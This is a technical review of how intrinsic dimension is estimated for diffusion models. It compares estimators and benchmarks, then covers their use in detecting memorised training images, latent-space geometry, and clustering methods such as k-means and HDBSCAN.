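Kamkari and colleagues compute FLIPD at 50 noise levels and use an algorithm called kneedle to choose the level at the knee, where the curve bends most sharply from steep to flat. On a mixture of flat pieces with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions, this reduced the average error from 39.5 at a fixed low noise level to 14.3. On a simple shape in the plane, it raised the error from 0.14 to 0.42.

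A knee detector will usually return a knee even when the curve has no flat stretch. One common rule takes the point furthest from the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve. For the data with spreads of $1/i$, FLIPD at the centre is about $\pi/(2\sigma)-0.5$. On this curve, the rule always gives the geometric mean of the lowest and highest noise levels searched. Searching from 0.01 to 1 gives σ = 0.1 and a dimension of 15, while starting from 0.001 gives a dimension of 49.

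Knee detection worked in Kamkari and colleagues' experiments with fully connected networks. When they used U-Nets instead on ordinary image data, the curves had either no knee or a knee at a negative dimension. This surprised them, because the U-Nets produced much better images. They suggest that convolutions make a U-Net very good at removing fine-grained noise but less good at removing noise that varies slowly across the image. The resulting error in the score would hardly be visible in the images, but FLIPD adds it up over all directions. For an image of 784 pixels with a true dimension of 130, FLIPD falls to zero if the derivative of the score is 20% too large on average in the 654 normal directions. After that, they set the noise level for U-Nets by hand.

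Osada offers a check based on the eigenvalues. The "transition mass" is the share of eigenvalues within 0.2 of LHSD's cutoff, $0.1/\sigma^2$. One computes it at many noise levels and picks a level in the valley where it is close to zero, with the tangent eigenvalues below the cutoff and the normal ones above. A transition mass near zero isn't enough on its own, because it also occurs when both groups are on the same side of the cutoff.

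The check improves on looking for a knee because it tests the assumption behind the estimate, but it covers only a narrow window around the cutoff. In Osada's worked example, the normal eigenvalues lie at about 50 and the cutoff at about 5. Even if the eigenvalues were spread evenly from 0 to 50, with no gap, only 0.8% would lie within 0.2 of the cutoff. One therefore has to look at the full histogram, as Osada also recommends. He shows such histograms for nine artificial data sets, which have a gap by construction. He also shows that the gap closes as noise increases, because the normal eigenvalues shrink while the tangent ones spread out. For a curved 900-dimensional manifold in 3,072 dimensions, the gap was still present at a diffusion time of 0.60 but gone at 0.65.

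### Three benchmarks

Three papers compare the estimators on artificial data of known dimension. The figures below are average errors in dimensions:

| Test | FLIPD | Denoising loss | LHSD | ESS | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamkari and colleagues, ten sets in 100 dimensions | 1.3 | – | – | 5.4 | 10.0 |
| Kamkari and colleagues, three sets in 800 dimensions | 15.4 | – | – | 6.4 | 1.0 |
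| Kamkari and colleagues, four sets in 1,000 dimensions | 12.8 | – | – | 12.3 | 117 |
| Yeats and colleagues, five sets, transformer, σ = 0.05 | 4.3 | 3.2 | – | 7.1 | – |
| Osada, nine sets | 307 | – | 6.6 | 313 | 336 |

Each paper's new method does well on the tests its authors chose, and FLIPD's error varies from about 1 to about 300 depending on who runs it.

Kamkari and colleagues drew a million points from each distribution and trained a fully connected network on them. In 800 or more dimensions, they gave the neighbour methods only 4,096 points, because computing all the distances between a million points would have taken more than a day. They also set the number of neighbours to 1,000, about a quarter of those points. With these settings, the maximum likelihood estimate for a 900-dimensional cube was 90. ESS still beat FLIPD in both high-dimensional groups.

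The errors printed for FLIPD are also hard to reconcile with its average estimates. On a curved 500-dimensional manifold, the average estimate was 583, so the average error must be at least 83, but the paper gives 21.8. Four of the other sets in 800 or 1,000 dimensions have the same problem. If the average estimates are right, FLIPD's error in the 1,000-dimensional group is at least 41.

FLIPD ranked the points in every mixture correctly by dimension, which Kamkari and colleagues consider its main strength. The neighbour-based maximum likelihood estimate also ranked them almost perfectly, even on the mixture of 10, 80 and 200 dimensions, where its average error was 72. Ranking points correctly is an easy test when the true dimensions are that far apart.

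In Yeats and colleagues' benchmark, the noise level and the network affected the error at least as much as the estimator did. With a transformer, raising σ from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the average error of the denoising loss from 7.0 to 3.2 and that of FLIPD from 10.2 to 4.3. With a fully connected network, the denoising loss had an error of 7.5 at best, slightly worse than ESS, which needs no network. Most of that error came from the Clifford torus, a 32-dimensional surface on which the error was 29 with the fully connected network and 4 with the transformer. On the sphere, FLIPD was more accurate than the denoising loss at every noise level with both networks.

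Osada's average error of 307 for FLIPD comes mostly from two of the nine sets, both curved manifolds in 3,072 dimensions, where the errors were 783 and 1,241. FLIPD's median error was 86, compared with 5 for LHSD, though FLIPD was slightly better on three of the flat sets. Osada used convolutional U-Nets for all nine sets, and Kamkari and colleagues had found FLIPD unreliable with this type of network. He reshaped random vectors into grids to make the data, so neighbouring entries had no special relation for a convolution to use. But he also gave FLIPD an advantage by reporting its result at whichever noise level turned out best.

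The comparison with neighbour methods is weaker. Osada allowed 200 neighbours per point, so local PCA could not find more than 200 dimensions, but three of the nine datasets have 900. Those three account for 88% of local PCA's total error.

Osada chose five Lanczos steps after comparing settings on the same nine sets. Using 20 steps should be more exact, but it raised the average error from 6.6 to 9.0, and the error on one of the 900-dimensional sets from 19 to 40. He attributes this to accumulating rounding errors. LHSD's advantage over FLIPD on these data is far too large for the choice of five steps to explain, but 6.6 is probably somewhat optimistic. Accuracy depended little on the amount of training data. With 50,000 samples instead of 500,000, the error on two of the sets rose by less than one dimension.

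Data sets with the same description can differ between papers. Osada noticed that Kamkari and colleagues say they bend their manifolds with neural spline flows, a type of invertible network, while their published code uses a series of sine functions.

Tempczyk and colleagues, who developed LIDL, published a separate critique of such benchmarks in 2026. According to Osada, they found that diffusion-based estimators fail when the data have far fewer dimensions than the array that holds them, as images do. They also proposed a more realistic test, which turns points on a simple shape into pictures. It passes each point's coordinates through random sine and cosine waves and uses the results as weights for the principal components of a set of sneaker photographs. Each picture has 784 pixels, but the dimension of the set of pictures is still that of the shape.

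Osada ran this test on three shapes with one to three dimensions. FLIPD's errors were 0.3, 1.6 and 1.6, and LHSD's were all between 0.6 and 0.7. The averages printed next to these errors do not match them. The two methods' errors differ much less here than on the nine sets, although an error of 1.6 is large for a shape with at most three dimensions.

### The dimension of MNIST

Nobody knows the correct dimension for real images, and published estimates disagree even for MNIST, the simplest common data set. Using a fully connected network, Kamkari and colleagues found an average dimension of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. When they used a U-Net on the same data, the knee was missing or gave a negative dimension. Brown and colleagues had earlier published lower estimates for MNIST.

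Kamkari and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier work to the tendency of neighbour methods to underestimate dimension. In their benchmark, the maximum likelihood estimate for a 90-dimensional cloud was 50, even with a million points. With 60,000 samples, the size of the MNIST training set, TwoNN would estimate the dimension of a 130-dimensional Gaussian cloud at roughly half its true value. The bias can therefore explain a factor of two, but not a much larger gap.

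Scale is another likely reason. The knee for MNIST was at a diffusion time of 0.1, where the noise under the schedule used is about a third as large as the standard deviation of the pixels. An estimate at that level leaves out most variation that is much fainter than the noise. In neighbour methods, the distance to the nearest image sets the scale, so the user doesn't choose it.

More data would settle the matter only slowly. Under the minimax result that Seo and colleagues published in September 2026, the error from having only $n$ samples and the bias from a finite noise level balance at about $\sigma=n^{-1/(d+4)}$ on the least favourable data, ignoring constants. With five billion images, this noise level is 0.2 of the data's own scale for 10 dimensions and 0.74 for 70, which in the worst case is too large to resolve fine structure. An estimate of a high dimension at a fine scale therefore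 relies on the network's assumptions about images being correct, and the check with two types of network tests those assumptions.

### Robot arms

Robot arms provide data that are less artificial than random clouds and still have a known dimension. In *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics*, Rogel Garcia, Kyaw and Kelly (2026) trained diffusion models on the joint angles that let an arm meet a given requirement. An arm with seven joints can move in seven independent ways. Keeping its hand at a fixed point in space removes three of these, so the suitable joint angles form a four-dimensional manifold. The study used seven such requirements on a six-joint and a seven-joint arm, which gave manifolds with dimensions from 0 to 6.

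The normal bundle estimator gave the correct dimension in all 13 cases with a dimension above zero. In the remaining case, the arm can only take a few separate positions, so the dimension is 0, which the estimator's usual rule can't return. Adding a singular value of zero to the end of the list fixed this, because the largest drop can then come after the last original one. The neighbour-based maximum likelihood estimate and PCA were too low for most requirements, and their error grew with the true dimension.

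This is good evidence that a diffusion model can learn the dimension of curved manifolds that change with its prompt-like input. However, the estimates were correct only at intermediate noise levels, and one can identify that range when the true dimension is known. The arrays also had only 12 or 14 numbers, and the thickness effect, the main difficulty for latents, is a thousand times weaker in these arrays than in latents.

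Rogel Garcia and colleagues also used a check that doesn't require knowing the true dimension. They compared estimates at joint angles from the training set with estimates at angles the model had not seen, using a version of the estimator that can return fractions. For the six-joint arm, whose data were arrays of 12 numbers, 500 training examples gave an estimate of 1.4 at seen points and almost 11 at unseen ones. Memorisation would produce this gap. Around a memorised point, the score points inwards from every direction, so all directions look normal. At an unseen point, it points towards the nearest memorised one, so only one direction looks normal and the other 11 look tangent. With 50,000 examples, the two estimates differed by less than 0.3 for all seven requirements. For the seven-joint arm, the gap closed for four of the seven requirements and was still shrinking for the other three.

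### A checking procedure

The first step in checking an estimate is to test the method on a manifold of known dimension. For a VAE latent, one can draw simple scenes in which a known number of controls set the position, size and colour of a few objects, encode the pictures, and train the same kind of denoiser on the results. The number of samples should be the same as in the real measurement. The tests should cover several dimensions, some below and some above the expected answer, since an estimator that always returns 70 would pass a single test at 70. Adding a little Gaussian noise of known size to the latents thickens the manifold, and the denoising loss at each noise level should then exceed the known dimension by about the amount in the formula above.

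The next step is to estimate the dimension of the real latents at ten or more noise levels, from below the suspected thickness to the full width of the data, and publish the whole curve. Noise levels from different models are comparable only after dividing each by its model's scaling factor for the data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 multiplies its latents by $1-\sigma$, so a published σ of 0.5 means noise of size 1 on the scale of the original latent. The calculation should use full precision, because Yeats and colleagues found that both common half-precision formats changed the estimates, and changed FLIPD's more than those from the denoising loss.

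Thin directions make an estimator that sums over directions, such as the denoising loss, differ from one that counts them, such as LHSD, so it is useful to run both at each noise level. In the thickness example at σ = 0.1, they give 260 and 102. If the two agree over a range of noise levels and the eigenvalues have a gap there, the dimension at that scale is well defined. If the count keeps changing with the noise level, the result to report is the curve of count against noise level rather than a single number.

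The next check is to repeat the measurement with a second type of network trained on the same data, such as a transformer in place of a U-Net. A large difference between the networks means that the estimate describes the network more than the images. Another check is to compare each network's estimates for training images and for images it has not seen, where a large difference points to memorisation. For a public model, the unseen images can be photographs taken after its training data were collected.

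Finally, the estimate should be reported with its range over noise levels, estimators and networks, and with the spread between images. With eight draws of noise per image and a dimension of 70, the random error of the denoising loss is about 4 for one image and about 0.2 for the average of 500 images. An interval based on that error alone would be less than one dimension wide, but in the thickness example, changing σ from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the estimate from 260 to 726.

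## What dimension estimates have been shown to predict

The true dimension of a real photograph is unknown, but one can check whether an estimate predicts something observable, such as how detailed an image looks or whether the model copied it from its training data.

### Image complexity

A detailed image should have more ways to change than a plain one, and so a higher local dimension. Kamkari and colleagues tested this against the size of each image's PNG file. PNG compression loses nothing, so a flat background takes little space and fine texture takes a lot. They took 4,096 images from each of four data sets and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the images in the same order and near 0 when the two orders are unrelated:

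| Estimator | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIPD | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Normal bundle | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| ESS | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Local PCA | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.01 |

FLIPD did this with U-Nets, the type of network whose curves had no usable knee, so it can rank images sensibly even when its dimension values are not sensible. The normal bundle estimator used the same networks and estimates the same quantity, but it did much worse on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN. At least one of the two must therefore be ranking the images in those datasets by something other than dimension. Comparing their rankings with PNG size can't show which one, because, as Kamkari and colleagues point out, even a perfect estimator need not match PNG size exactly.

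FLIPD adds little for someone who only wants to sort small images by detail. File size is quick to compute, needs no model, and accounts for 67% to 78% of the variance in FLIPD's ranks. The remaining variance is either information that file size misses or error. The correlation may also arise because a denoiser has trouble telling faint texture from noise. Any measure of how hard an image is to denoise will therefore tend to follow texture, whether or not the texture consists of independent directions.

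The evidence that FLIPD measures something beyond file size comes from higher noise levels. As the noise increased, the correlation with file size fell, but the images with the lowest estimates still looked simpler than those with the highest. Kamkari and colleagues also used FLIPD with Stable Diffusion 1.5, at a diffusion time of 0.3, to sort 1,600 images from LAION, a large collection of web images. Under that model's schedule, the noise at this time is about 0.8 times as large as the spread of the latents, so fine texture should have little effect on the estimates. The FLIPD order depended more on what was in the picture, and less on details such as colouring, than the PNG order did. However, they judged this by eye, and they used only one random vector per image, which adds error to the estimates. A better test would be to have people rate the images and see whether FLIPD predicts their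 ratings among images with similar file sizes.

File size and dimension should differ most for a detailed picture that the model can make in only one way, because its file is large but its dimension is zero.

### Memorisation

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce training images, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models* (Ross, Kamkari and colleagues, 2024) explains this by comparing, at an image $x$, the dimension $\mathrm{LID}_\theta(x)$ of the manifold the model has learned with the dimension $\mathrm{LID}_*(x)$ of the manifold the data come from.

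If $\mathrm{LID}_\theta(x)=0$, the model can generate only $x$ itself in that region. A low value above zero corresponds to a partial copy, as when a model repeats the layout of a training image but varies its colours. Partial copies can be far from the original in pixel distance, so a search for the nearest training image may miss them.

Comparing the model's LID with that of the data separates two causes. When $\mathrm{LID}_\theta(x)<\mathrm{LID}_*(x)$, the model has overfit by losing directions that the data have, and more data or a better model could help. When the two are equally low, the model has learned its data correctly and the problem is in the data.

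Duplicated images are the main example of the second cause. A distribution spread smoothly over a manifold would practically never produce exactly the same image twice. If copies keep turning up, the distribution must have a lump of probability at that image, which makes it an isolated point of dimension 0. A model that generalises better will reproduce the lump faithfully, so the remedy is to remove the duplicates. Very specific prompts work in a similar way. A prompt can only take directions away, so

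$$\mathrm{LID}_*(x\mid c)\le\mathrm{LID}_*(x)$$

for any prompt $c$, and "The Great Wave off Kanagawa" leaves very few.

*Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (2026) uses the same framework but treats duplicates as sampling bias rather than a property of the data. The disagreement is about which distribution is the true one, and measuring the model can't settle it. If the true distribution is the web as crawled, including copies, a duplicated poster has dimension 0 and the model is correct to reproduce it. If it is the range of posters that could exist, the model has overfitted to a biased sample.

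### Tests of the memorisation framework

Ross and colleagues began with data of known dimension, drawn from a circle and a point mass at its centre. One of the 100 training points lay on the circle but far from the others. The trained model produced near-copies of both that point and the centre, and the FLIPD estimate of dimension was near 0 at both. The true dimension is 1 at the isolated point and 0 at the centre, so only the copying of the isolated point is overfitting.

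Researchers generated 50,000 images with each of two models trained on CIFAR-10, a diffusion model and a GAN. They used two distance measures to find likely copies of training images, then labelled these by hand as exact copies, partial copies or not memorised. The learned dimension was generally lower for the copies. They also estimated the dimension of the data by applying local PCA to the training images. This estimate was low for the originals of exact copies, which suggests that the data caused the copying. For the originals of the diffusion model's partial copies, it was about the same as for other images, which suggests overfitting.

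This is reasonable evidence that copies have low dimension, but weaker evidence about the causes. The learned dimension was estimated from the normal bundle for the diffusion model and from the rank of the generator's Jacobian for the GAN. Neither method has the same biases as local PCA, so the difference between its estimate and a local PCA estimate at a single image is not meaningful. The only meaningful comparisons are between groups of images measured with the same estimator.

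A test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared 86 known memorised images with 4,251 others. No estimator of the data's dimension works at that scale, so the test could only check whether a low learned dimension indicates memorisation. FLIPD estimates of the learned dimension were lower for the memorised images, both with and without their captions. The length of the guidance vector, which is the difference between the scores with the caption and with an empty prompt, is a simpler signal and separated the groups better. However, computing it requires the caption, which FLIPD can do without.

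To prevent copying, Ross and colleagues also found the words in a prompt that contributed most to each signal and had GPT-4 reword them. Using either signal reduced copying while keeping images closer to the prompt than rewording random words did. The two signals worked about equally well, so the dimension estimate has not yet outperformed the simpler measure when a caption is available.

### Copies or just simple images?

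An image of a plain blue sky has a low dimension whether or not the model memorised it. Ross and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 images with simple backgrounds received estimates as low as those of memorised copies. Simple images are also memorised more often, so a method that only detected simplicity would still detect copies fairly well. They also found that adjusting prompts during sampling to raise FLIPD directly could produce images full of chaotic texture with an artificially high dimension.

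Osada addressed the overlap by choosing non-memorised images whose PNG sizes matched those of the memorised ones. On a CIFAR-10 diffusion model, LHSD then separated the two groups with an AUROC of 99.87%. If one image is drawn at random from each group, the memorised image has the lower estimate in all but about one in 770 pairs. Image simplicity, at least as measured by PNG size, therefore cannot explain the separation.

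An AUROC doesn't account for how rare copies are, so it doesn't show what share of a detector's flags would be wrong in use. If one image in 10,000 is a copy, a detector that catches every copy and wrongly flags 1% of other images will raise about 100 false alarms for each copy it finds. The area under Osada's precision-recall curve, 99.55%, does take false alarms into account, but only for the mix of images in his test set. The main result also covers only LHSD, so it doesn't show how much better LHSD is than FLIPD or a search for the nearest training image. Although the abstract mentions large-scale diffusion models, this test used a model that generates 32 × 32 pixel images.

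### Shrinking the training set

Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024), in *Losing dimensions*, trained diffusion models on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, CelebA-HQ faces and photographs of churches, changing only the number of images. Because the images come from the same distribution each time, any fall in the learned dimension must be due to overfitting, so they didn't need to estimate the data's dimension.

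The estimated dimension was stable with around 10,000 training images or more, fell gradually between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero below that. Achilli and colleagues conclude that models memorise one direction at a time. The gradual fall supports this, although an average over runs can also fall gradually when the dimension collapses abruptly in each run but at different training set sizes. They measured the dimension around the all-zero array, which is not one of the training images, so the curve is weaker evidence about any particular image than the CIFAR-10 tests are.

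Their theory explains why directions should disappear in order. At high noise, the score at a point $x$ averages over many training images. Below a certain noise variance $t_c$, it depends on only a few of them, and the model starts to pull towards individual examples. For data on a flat manifold with variance $\sigma_i^2$ along axis $i$, the approximate threshold is

$$t_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{D}{2\ln N}\left(\frac{r}{2}+\omega^2(x)\right)},$$

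where $N$ is the number of training images, $r$ is the average of $\sigma_i^4$ over the $D$ axes, and $\omega^2(x)$ is the average of $x_i^2\sigma_i^2$. This form requires $\ln N$ to be large compared with $D$, which is never true of images, and the general case needs an implicit equation. But it shows the pattern. The second term is largest for points far out along a wide direction, so memorisation starts there at a higher noise level. Training examples lie further apart along wide directions, and the noise stops bridging those gaps first.

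The prediction is that a model trained on too little data loses its most prominent kinds of variation before its fine details. At intermediate training sizes, generated CIFAR-10 images and images of churches looked foggy and washed out, and Achilli and colleagues conjecture that this reflects the lost dimensions. Generated faces showed no obvious fogginess, so the link between fogginess and lost dimensions is uncertain.

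### Quality and diversity

Humayun, Amara and colleagues (2025), in *What Secrets Do Your Manifolds Hold?*, measured a different object, the map from latent to picture. Close to a latent $z$, a decoder behaves approximately like a linear map $Az+b$. Let $s_1,s_2,\dots$ be the non-zero singular values of $A$, which give the amount of stretching in each direction. Humayun and colleagues use three measures. The local scaling,

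$$\psi=\sum_i\ln s_i,$$

is the logarithm of how much the decoder expands a small volume. The local rank ν is the entropy-based effective rank of these singular values. Local complexity, the third, counts how many pieces of a piecewise-linear map meet a small neighbourhood of $z$, and so how sharply the map bends there.

Of the three, only the local rank is a dimension, and the experiments on Stable Diffusion give almost no information about its size. To save computation, Humayun and colleagues first projected the decoder's output onto 120 fixed random directions, so the rank can be at most 120. In the plots that compare prompts, it stays between about 118.8 and 119.8. A rank this close to the maximum mainly shows that the 120 singular values are nearly equal.

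Local scaling (ψ) gave the clearer results. When 50,000 real and generated images of ImageNet classes were grouped by ψ, diversity rose from the lowest groups to the middle and then fell. Diversity was measured by the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of distinct images in a set. A model trained to predict people's preferences gave generated images slightly higher scores as ψ rose, followed by a drop in the highest groups, mainly at weak guidance. Real images showed a different trend, but the preference model was trained on synthetic images and may be less reliable on real ones.

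Adding noise to 10,000 ImageNet photographs raised ψ and blurring them lowered it, so much of what ψ measures is again texture. The log-density of a picture equals the log-density of its latent minus ψ, so ψ measures only the decoder's contribution. Humayun and colleagues interpret a high ψ as low likelihood, which requires every latent to be equally likely.

They also compared 100 prompts known to cause memorisation with 100 ordinary captions, and average ψ and ν differed significantly between the two groups during denoising. This difference in averages is a much weaker result than the separation of individual images that Osada reports. Stronger guidance lowered both ψ and ν. The paper's text describes local complexity as both rising and falling with guidance.

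Steering experiments give the best evidence that scaling (ψ) is more than a by-product. Humayun and colleagues trained a network on up to 800,000 latents to predict which of five ranges ψ falls in, then used its gradient to steer sampling towards higher values. Across 2,560 pictures of dogs, the diversity score and predicted preference increased for most starting levels of ψ. Steering towards lower values blurred the pictures, while steering towards higher values gave them sharper detail, more contrast and more background, which could raise a diversity score even if the dogs themselves were no more varied.

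*Geometric Decoupling* (Liang, Chen and Lai, 2026) tested related measures on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, comparing ordinary prompts with odd ones, such as a melting chair or a chicken with teeth. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the rank correlation between local scaling and image detail was 0.84 for ordinary prompts and 0.82 for odd ones. The paper also measured local complexity, defined as how quickly the most sensitive direction rotates between neighbouring latents. Its correlation with image detail dropped from 0.41 for ordinary prompts to 0.08 for odd ones.

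The stable correlation between scaling and detail follows partly from how the two are defined. "Detail" here means the variance of fine structure in the change to the picture along its most sensitive direction, not in the finished picture itself. If every singular value doubled, scaling would rise and this variance would quadruple, with no new detail in the image.

Liang and colleagues also tried to detect odd prompts from single images. They report that the ratio of complexity to detail works, with an AUROC of 0.816, and that scaling fails, with 0.199. But 0.199 is far below chance (0.5), which means that scaling ranks most pairs in the wrong order. Reversing its sign gives 0.801, almost as good as the ratio.

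### Latent dimension and ease of generation

One might expect a latent space with fewer dimensions to be easier for a diffusion model to learn. Feng and colleagues found that this depends on which dimension is smaller and on what the network has to predict. They took DINOv2-L, whose features have 1,024 numbers per patch, and trained it further to reconstruct images. Reconstruction improved greatly, while the number of principal components that hold 90% of the variance fell from 672 to 129. They then trained text-to-image models on both versions, and on features from MAE, an encoder whose original training task was reconstruction:

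| Latent | Numbers per patch | Components for 90% | Network predicts | GenEval | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L, original | 1,024 | 672 | Velocity | 37.6 | 18.3 |
| DINOv2-L, tuned | 1,024 | 129 | Velocity | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| DINOv2-L, tuned | 1,024 | 129 | Clean latent | 39.5 | 16.8 |
| DINOv2-L, tuned and compressed | 32 | – | Velocity | 41.0 | 17.6 |
| MAE | 768 | 103 | Velocity | 36.2 | 22.2 |
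| MAE | 768 | 103 | Clean latent | 40.9 | 17.2 |

GenEval tests whether a picture contains the objects and colours that the prompt asks for, and higher is better. For FID, lower is better.

With the usual target, the lower effective dimension made generation worse. That target is the velocity, the noise minus the clean latent. Suppose that the clean latents lie in a flat subspace, and let $P$ be the projection onto it. For a noisy latent $z_t=(1-t)x_0+t\varepsilon$, the best prediction of the velocity is

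$$v(z_t,t)=v_{\parallel}(Pz_t,t)+\frac{1}{t}(I-P)z_t.$$

The first term lies within the subspace and concerns the data. The second is pure noise from the other directions, which the network has to copy from its input and rescale. When the subspace is small and the array is large, this noise makes up most of the output. If the network predicts the clean latent instead, the correct output in those directions is zero. In the experiments, performance recovered with this change.

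The explanation fits the results, but the table has no model trained to predict the clean latent from the original DINOv2-L features, so the change of target may help all latents, not low-dimensional ones in particular. The size of the collapse also depends on the threshold. The count for 90% of the variance fell by 81%, while the count for 99% fell by only 25%, from 965 to 726.

Compressing the array itself to 32 numbers per patch made the usual target work, whereas a narrow distribution inside a wide array was a problem until the target changed. The compressed version had the highest GenEval score in the table, but it lost some detail in reconstruction and had a slightly worse FID than the full-width model that predicts the clean latent.

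### Ranking and counting

For most of these successful predictions, the estimates only have to rank images correctly. To detect copies, for example, an estimator has to give them lower values than other images, and the user can set the threshold with known examples. An error that shifts every estimate by 5,000 doesn't change the ranking, so FLIPD values can still be useful when they are negative.

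The order holds only for a fixed model, prompt and noise level. Suppose one image can vary in 50 directions with a spread of 10, and another can vary in 10 directions with that spread plus 5,000 with a spread of 0.05. At σ = 0.1, the denoising loss gives a dimension of about 50 for the first and 210 for the second. At σ = 1, it gives 49 and 10. Both orders are valid, but sorting images from two models at different noise levels would compare scales as well as images. The prompt also has to match, since adding a caption can only lower the true dimension.

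Distinguishing between overfitting and duplicated data requires comparing the learned dimension with the data's dimension on a common scale, so ranking the estimates is not enough. Ross and colleagues could make this comparison only for groups of small images, and not for Stable Diffusion.

The available dimension estimates are poor guides to choosing the size of a latent space. Feng and colleagues used 32 numbers per patch, fewer than the 129 components of the tuned DINOv2-L features might suggest. They trained a small nonlinear network to produce these numbers, and got better text alignment than from any full-width DINOv2-L version trained on the same data. They learned that 32 was enough by training the generator.

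## Finding clusters and testing whether they carry meaning

A dimension estimate gives the number of ways images can vary, but not which images lie close together. To find semantic regions, parts of a latent space whose images people would describe alike, researchers usually look for clusters. This takes seven steps: choose the activations and noise level, pool the values across the image or keep their positions, normalise them, reduce the number of dimensions, cluster, label the clusters, and test them. The first four steps can determine the result because they set the distances between points, which are the only information a clustering program uses.

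### What the distances measure

VAE latents are laid out like small pictures, and the squared Euclidean distance between two of them is the sum of the squared differences at every position. Suppose a latent has 4,096 positions with four numbers each, and a cat covers 256 of those positions. If changing the background from grass to carpet shifts every number outside the cat by 0.5, the squared distance is 3,840. If changing the cat to a dog shifts every number inside that area by 1.5, the squared distance is 2,304. The cat on grass is then closer to a dog on grass than to the same cat on carpet. Moving the cat sideways also adds distance, even though the content stays the same. Clusters of raw VAE latents may therefore follow colour and layout more than content.

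Averaging each channel over all positions removes most of the layout. In the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1, this reduces 81,920 numbers to 1,280, and a picture and its mirror image land at almost the same point. Averaging also discards arrangements that people care about, such as which of two people is holding the knife. In the VAE latent, it leaves only four numbers, which describe little more than overall colour and brightness.

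If spatial positions are kept, the starting noise should be controlled because it strongly influences composition. *Decoding Diffusion* compares prompts only when they start from the same noise, then averages the differences over several seeds. With different noise, two prompts could appear far apart because the subject appeared on opposite sides of the image.

Normalising prevents a few channels with large values from dominating the distances. The usual steps are to subtract the average and scale each vector to length 1. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also whitens the vectors first, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. Whitening can erase clusters when there are fewer samples than dimensions. For example, 5,000 bottleneck activations span at most 4,999 directions after the average is subtracted, and whitening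 all of those directions puts every pair of samples at exactly the same distance.

Keeping only a few dozen principal components before whitening or clustering is safer. It also removes much of the faint variation that makes distances in high dimensions similar. But one of the discarded components may be what distinguishes two breeds of dog.

### The noise level at which classes separate best

The features of a diffusion model separate classes best at an intermediate noise level. In *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (NeurIPS 2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues measured this with linear probes, which are classifiers that draw flat boundaries between labelled examples. They added noise to images, recorded the model's internal features, and tested how well a probe could classify images it had not been trained on. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet,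 a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy first rose and then fell as the noise increased.

Their explanation uses a simplified data set in which each class varies mainly within its own flat subspace, with a spread of 1. It also varies faintly, with a spread of δ, in the subspaces of the other classes. The faint part stands for details such as the background. An ideal denoiser that knows the class keeps the following fractions of the two parts:

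$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2}.$$

For δ = 0.2, a noise level of 0.2 leaves 96% of the class part and 50% of the detail. A noise level of 1 leaves 50% of the class part and 4% of the detail, so the ratio of class to detail rises from 1.9 to 13. More noise therefore makes the class stand out, until there is so much that the denoiser can no longer identify the image's class. It then treats all the subspaces alike, and the advantage disappears. The best noise level depends on both effects, and hence on the data. The best level for a small pixel model is a poor guide to the best level for Stable Diffusion's latents, so it is necessary to try several.

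The peak also depended on how well the model had learned. Li and colleagues trained models on sets of 256 to 32,768 CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy peaked clearly with the larger training sets, but with the smallest ones it only fell as noise increased. A model trained on 4,096 images had a peak early in training but lost it as the model began to reproduce its training examples, so the lack of a peak may be a sign of memorisation.

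These experiments used labels throughout. A probe can find a class difference along one direction and ignore the rest, whereas clustering has to use every direction in its input.

### k-means and HDBSCAN

In k-means, the user chooses a number of groups, k, and the program places k centres, often at k randomly chosen points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats these two steps until no point changes group. Each round either lowers the total squared distance between the points and their centres or leaves it unchanged. Since the result depends on the starting centres, the user runs the program many times and keeps the result with the lowest total.

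K-means always returns k groups, whether or not the data have any. Given a single bell curve and k = 2, it splits the curve at its mean and places the centres about 0.8 standard deviations on either side. This split removes 64% of the variance even though the points are densest at the boundary between the two groups, so a large drop in variance is not evidence that the data contain clusters.

k-means can also miss a difference that a probe finds easily. Suppose two classes have centres 6 units apart with a spread of 1 around each. A linear probe misclassifies about one image in 700. Now add a second direction, unrelated to class, with a spread of 4. This might be brightness. Splitting the points by class lowers the average squared distance by 9.0, but splitting them into bright and dark lowers it by 10.2. With k = 2, the best result for k-means is therefore bright and dark, while the probe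 does as well as before.

HDBSCAN looks for dense regions instead, and does not need the number of clusters in advance. It works as follows:

1. For each point, find the distance to its m-th nearest neighbour, called the core distance. It is small where points are dense.
2. Define a new distance between two points as the largest of three numbers: the distance between them and their two core distances. This pushes isolated points further away.
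3. Connect all the points with the set of links that has the smallest total length under this new distance.
4. Remove the links from longest to shortest, so that the data break into smaller and smaller pieces. Treat a piece below a chosen minimum size as stray points.
5. Score each remaining piece by how long it survives. For every point in it, take 1 divided by the link length at which the point drops out, subtract 1 divided by the link length at which the piece first appeared, and add up the results.
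6. Keep the pieces that do not overlap and have the highest total score, and mark all other points as noise.

In a small example, seven points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30, with m = 1 and a minimum cluster size of 3. The longest link, of length 18, joins 30 to the rest, and removing it leaves 30 as a stray point. Removing the next, of length 8, produces two groups of three, which last until the links of length 1 are removed. Each of the six points in these groups adds 1/1 − 1/8 to their combined score, for a total of 5.25. The whole set scores only about 0.8, so HDBSCAN returns the two groups as clusters and 30 as noise.

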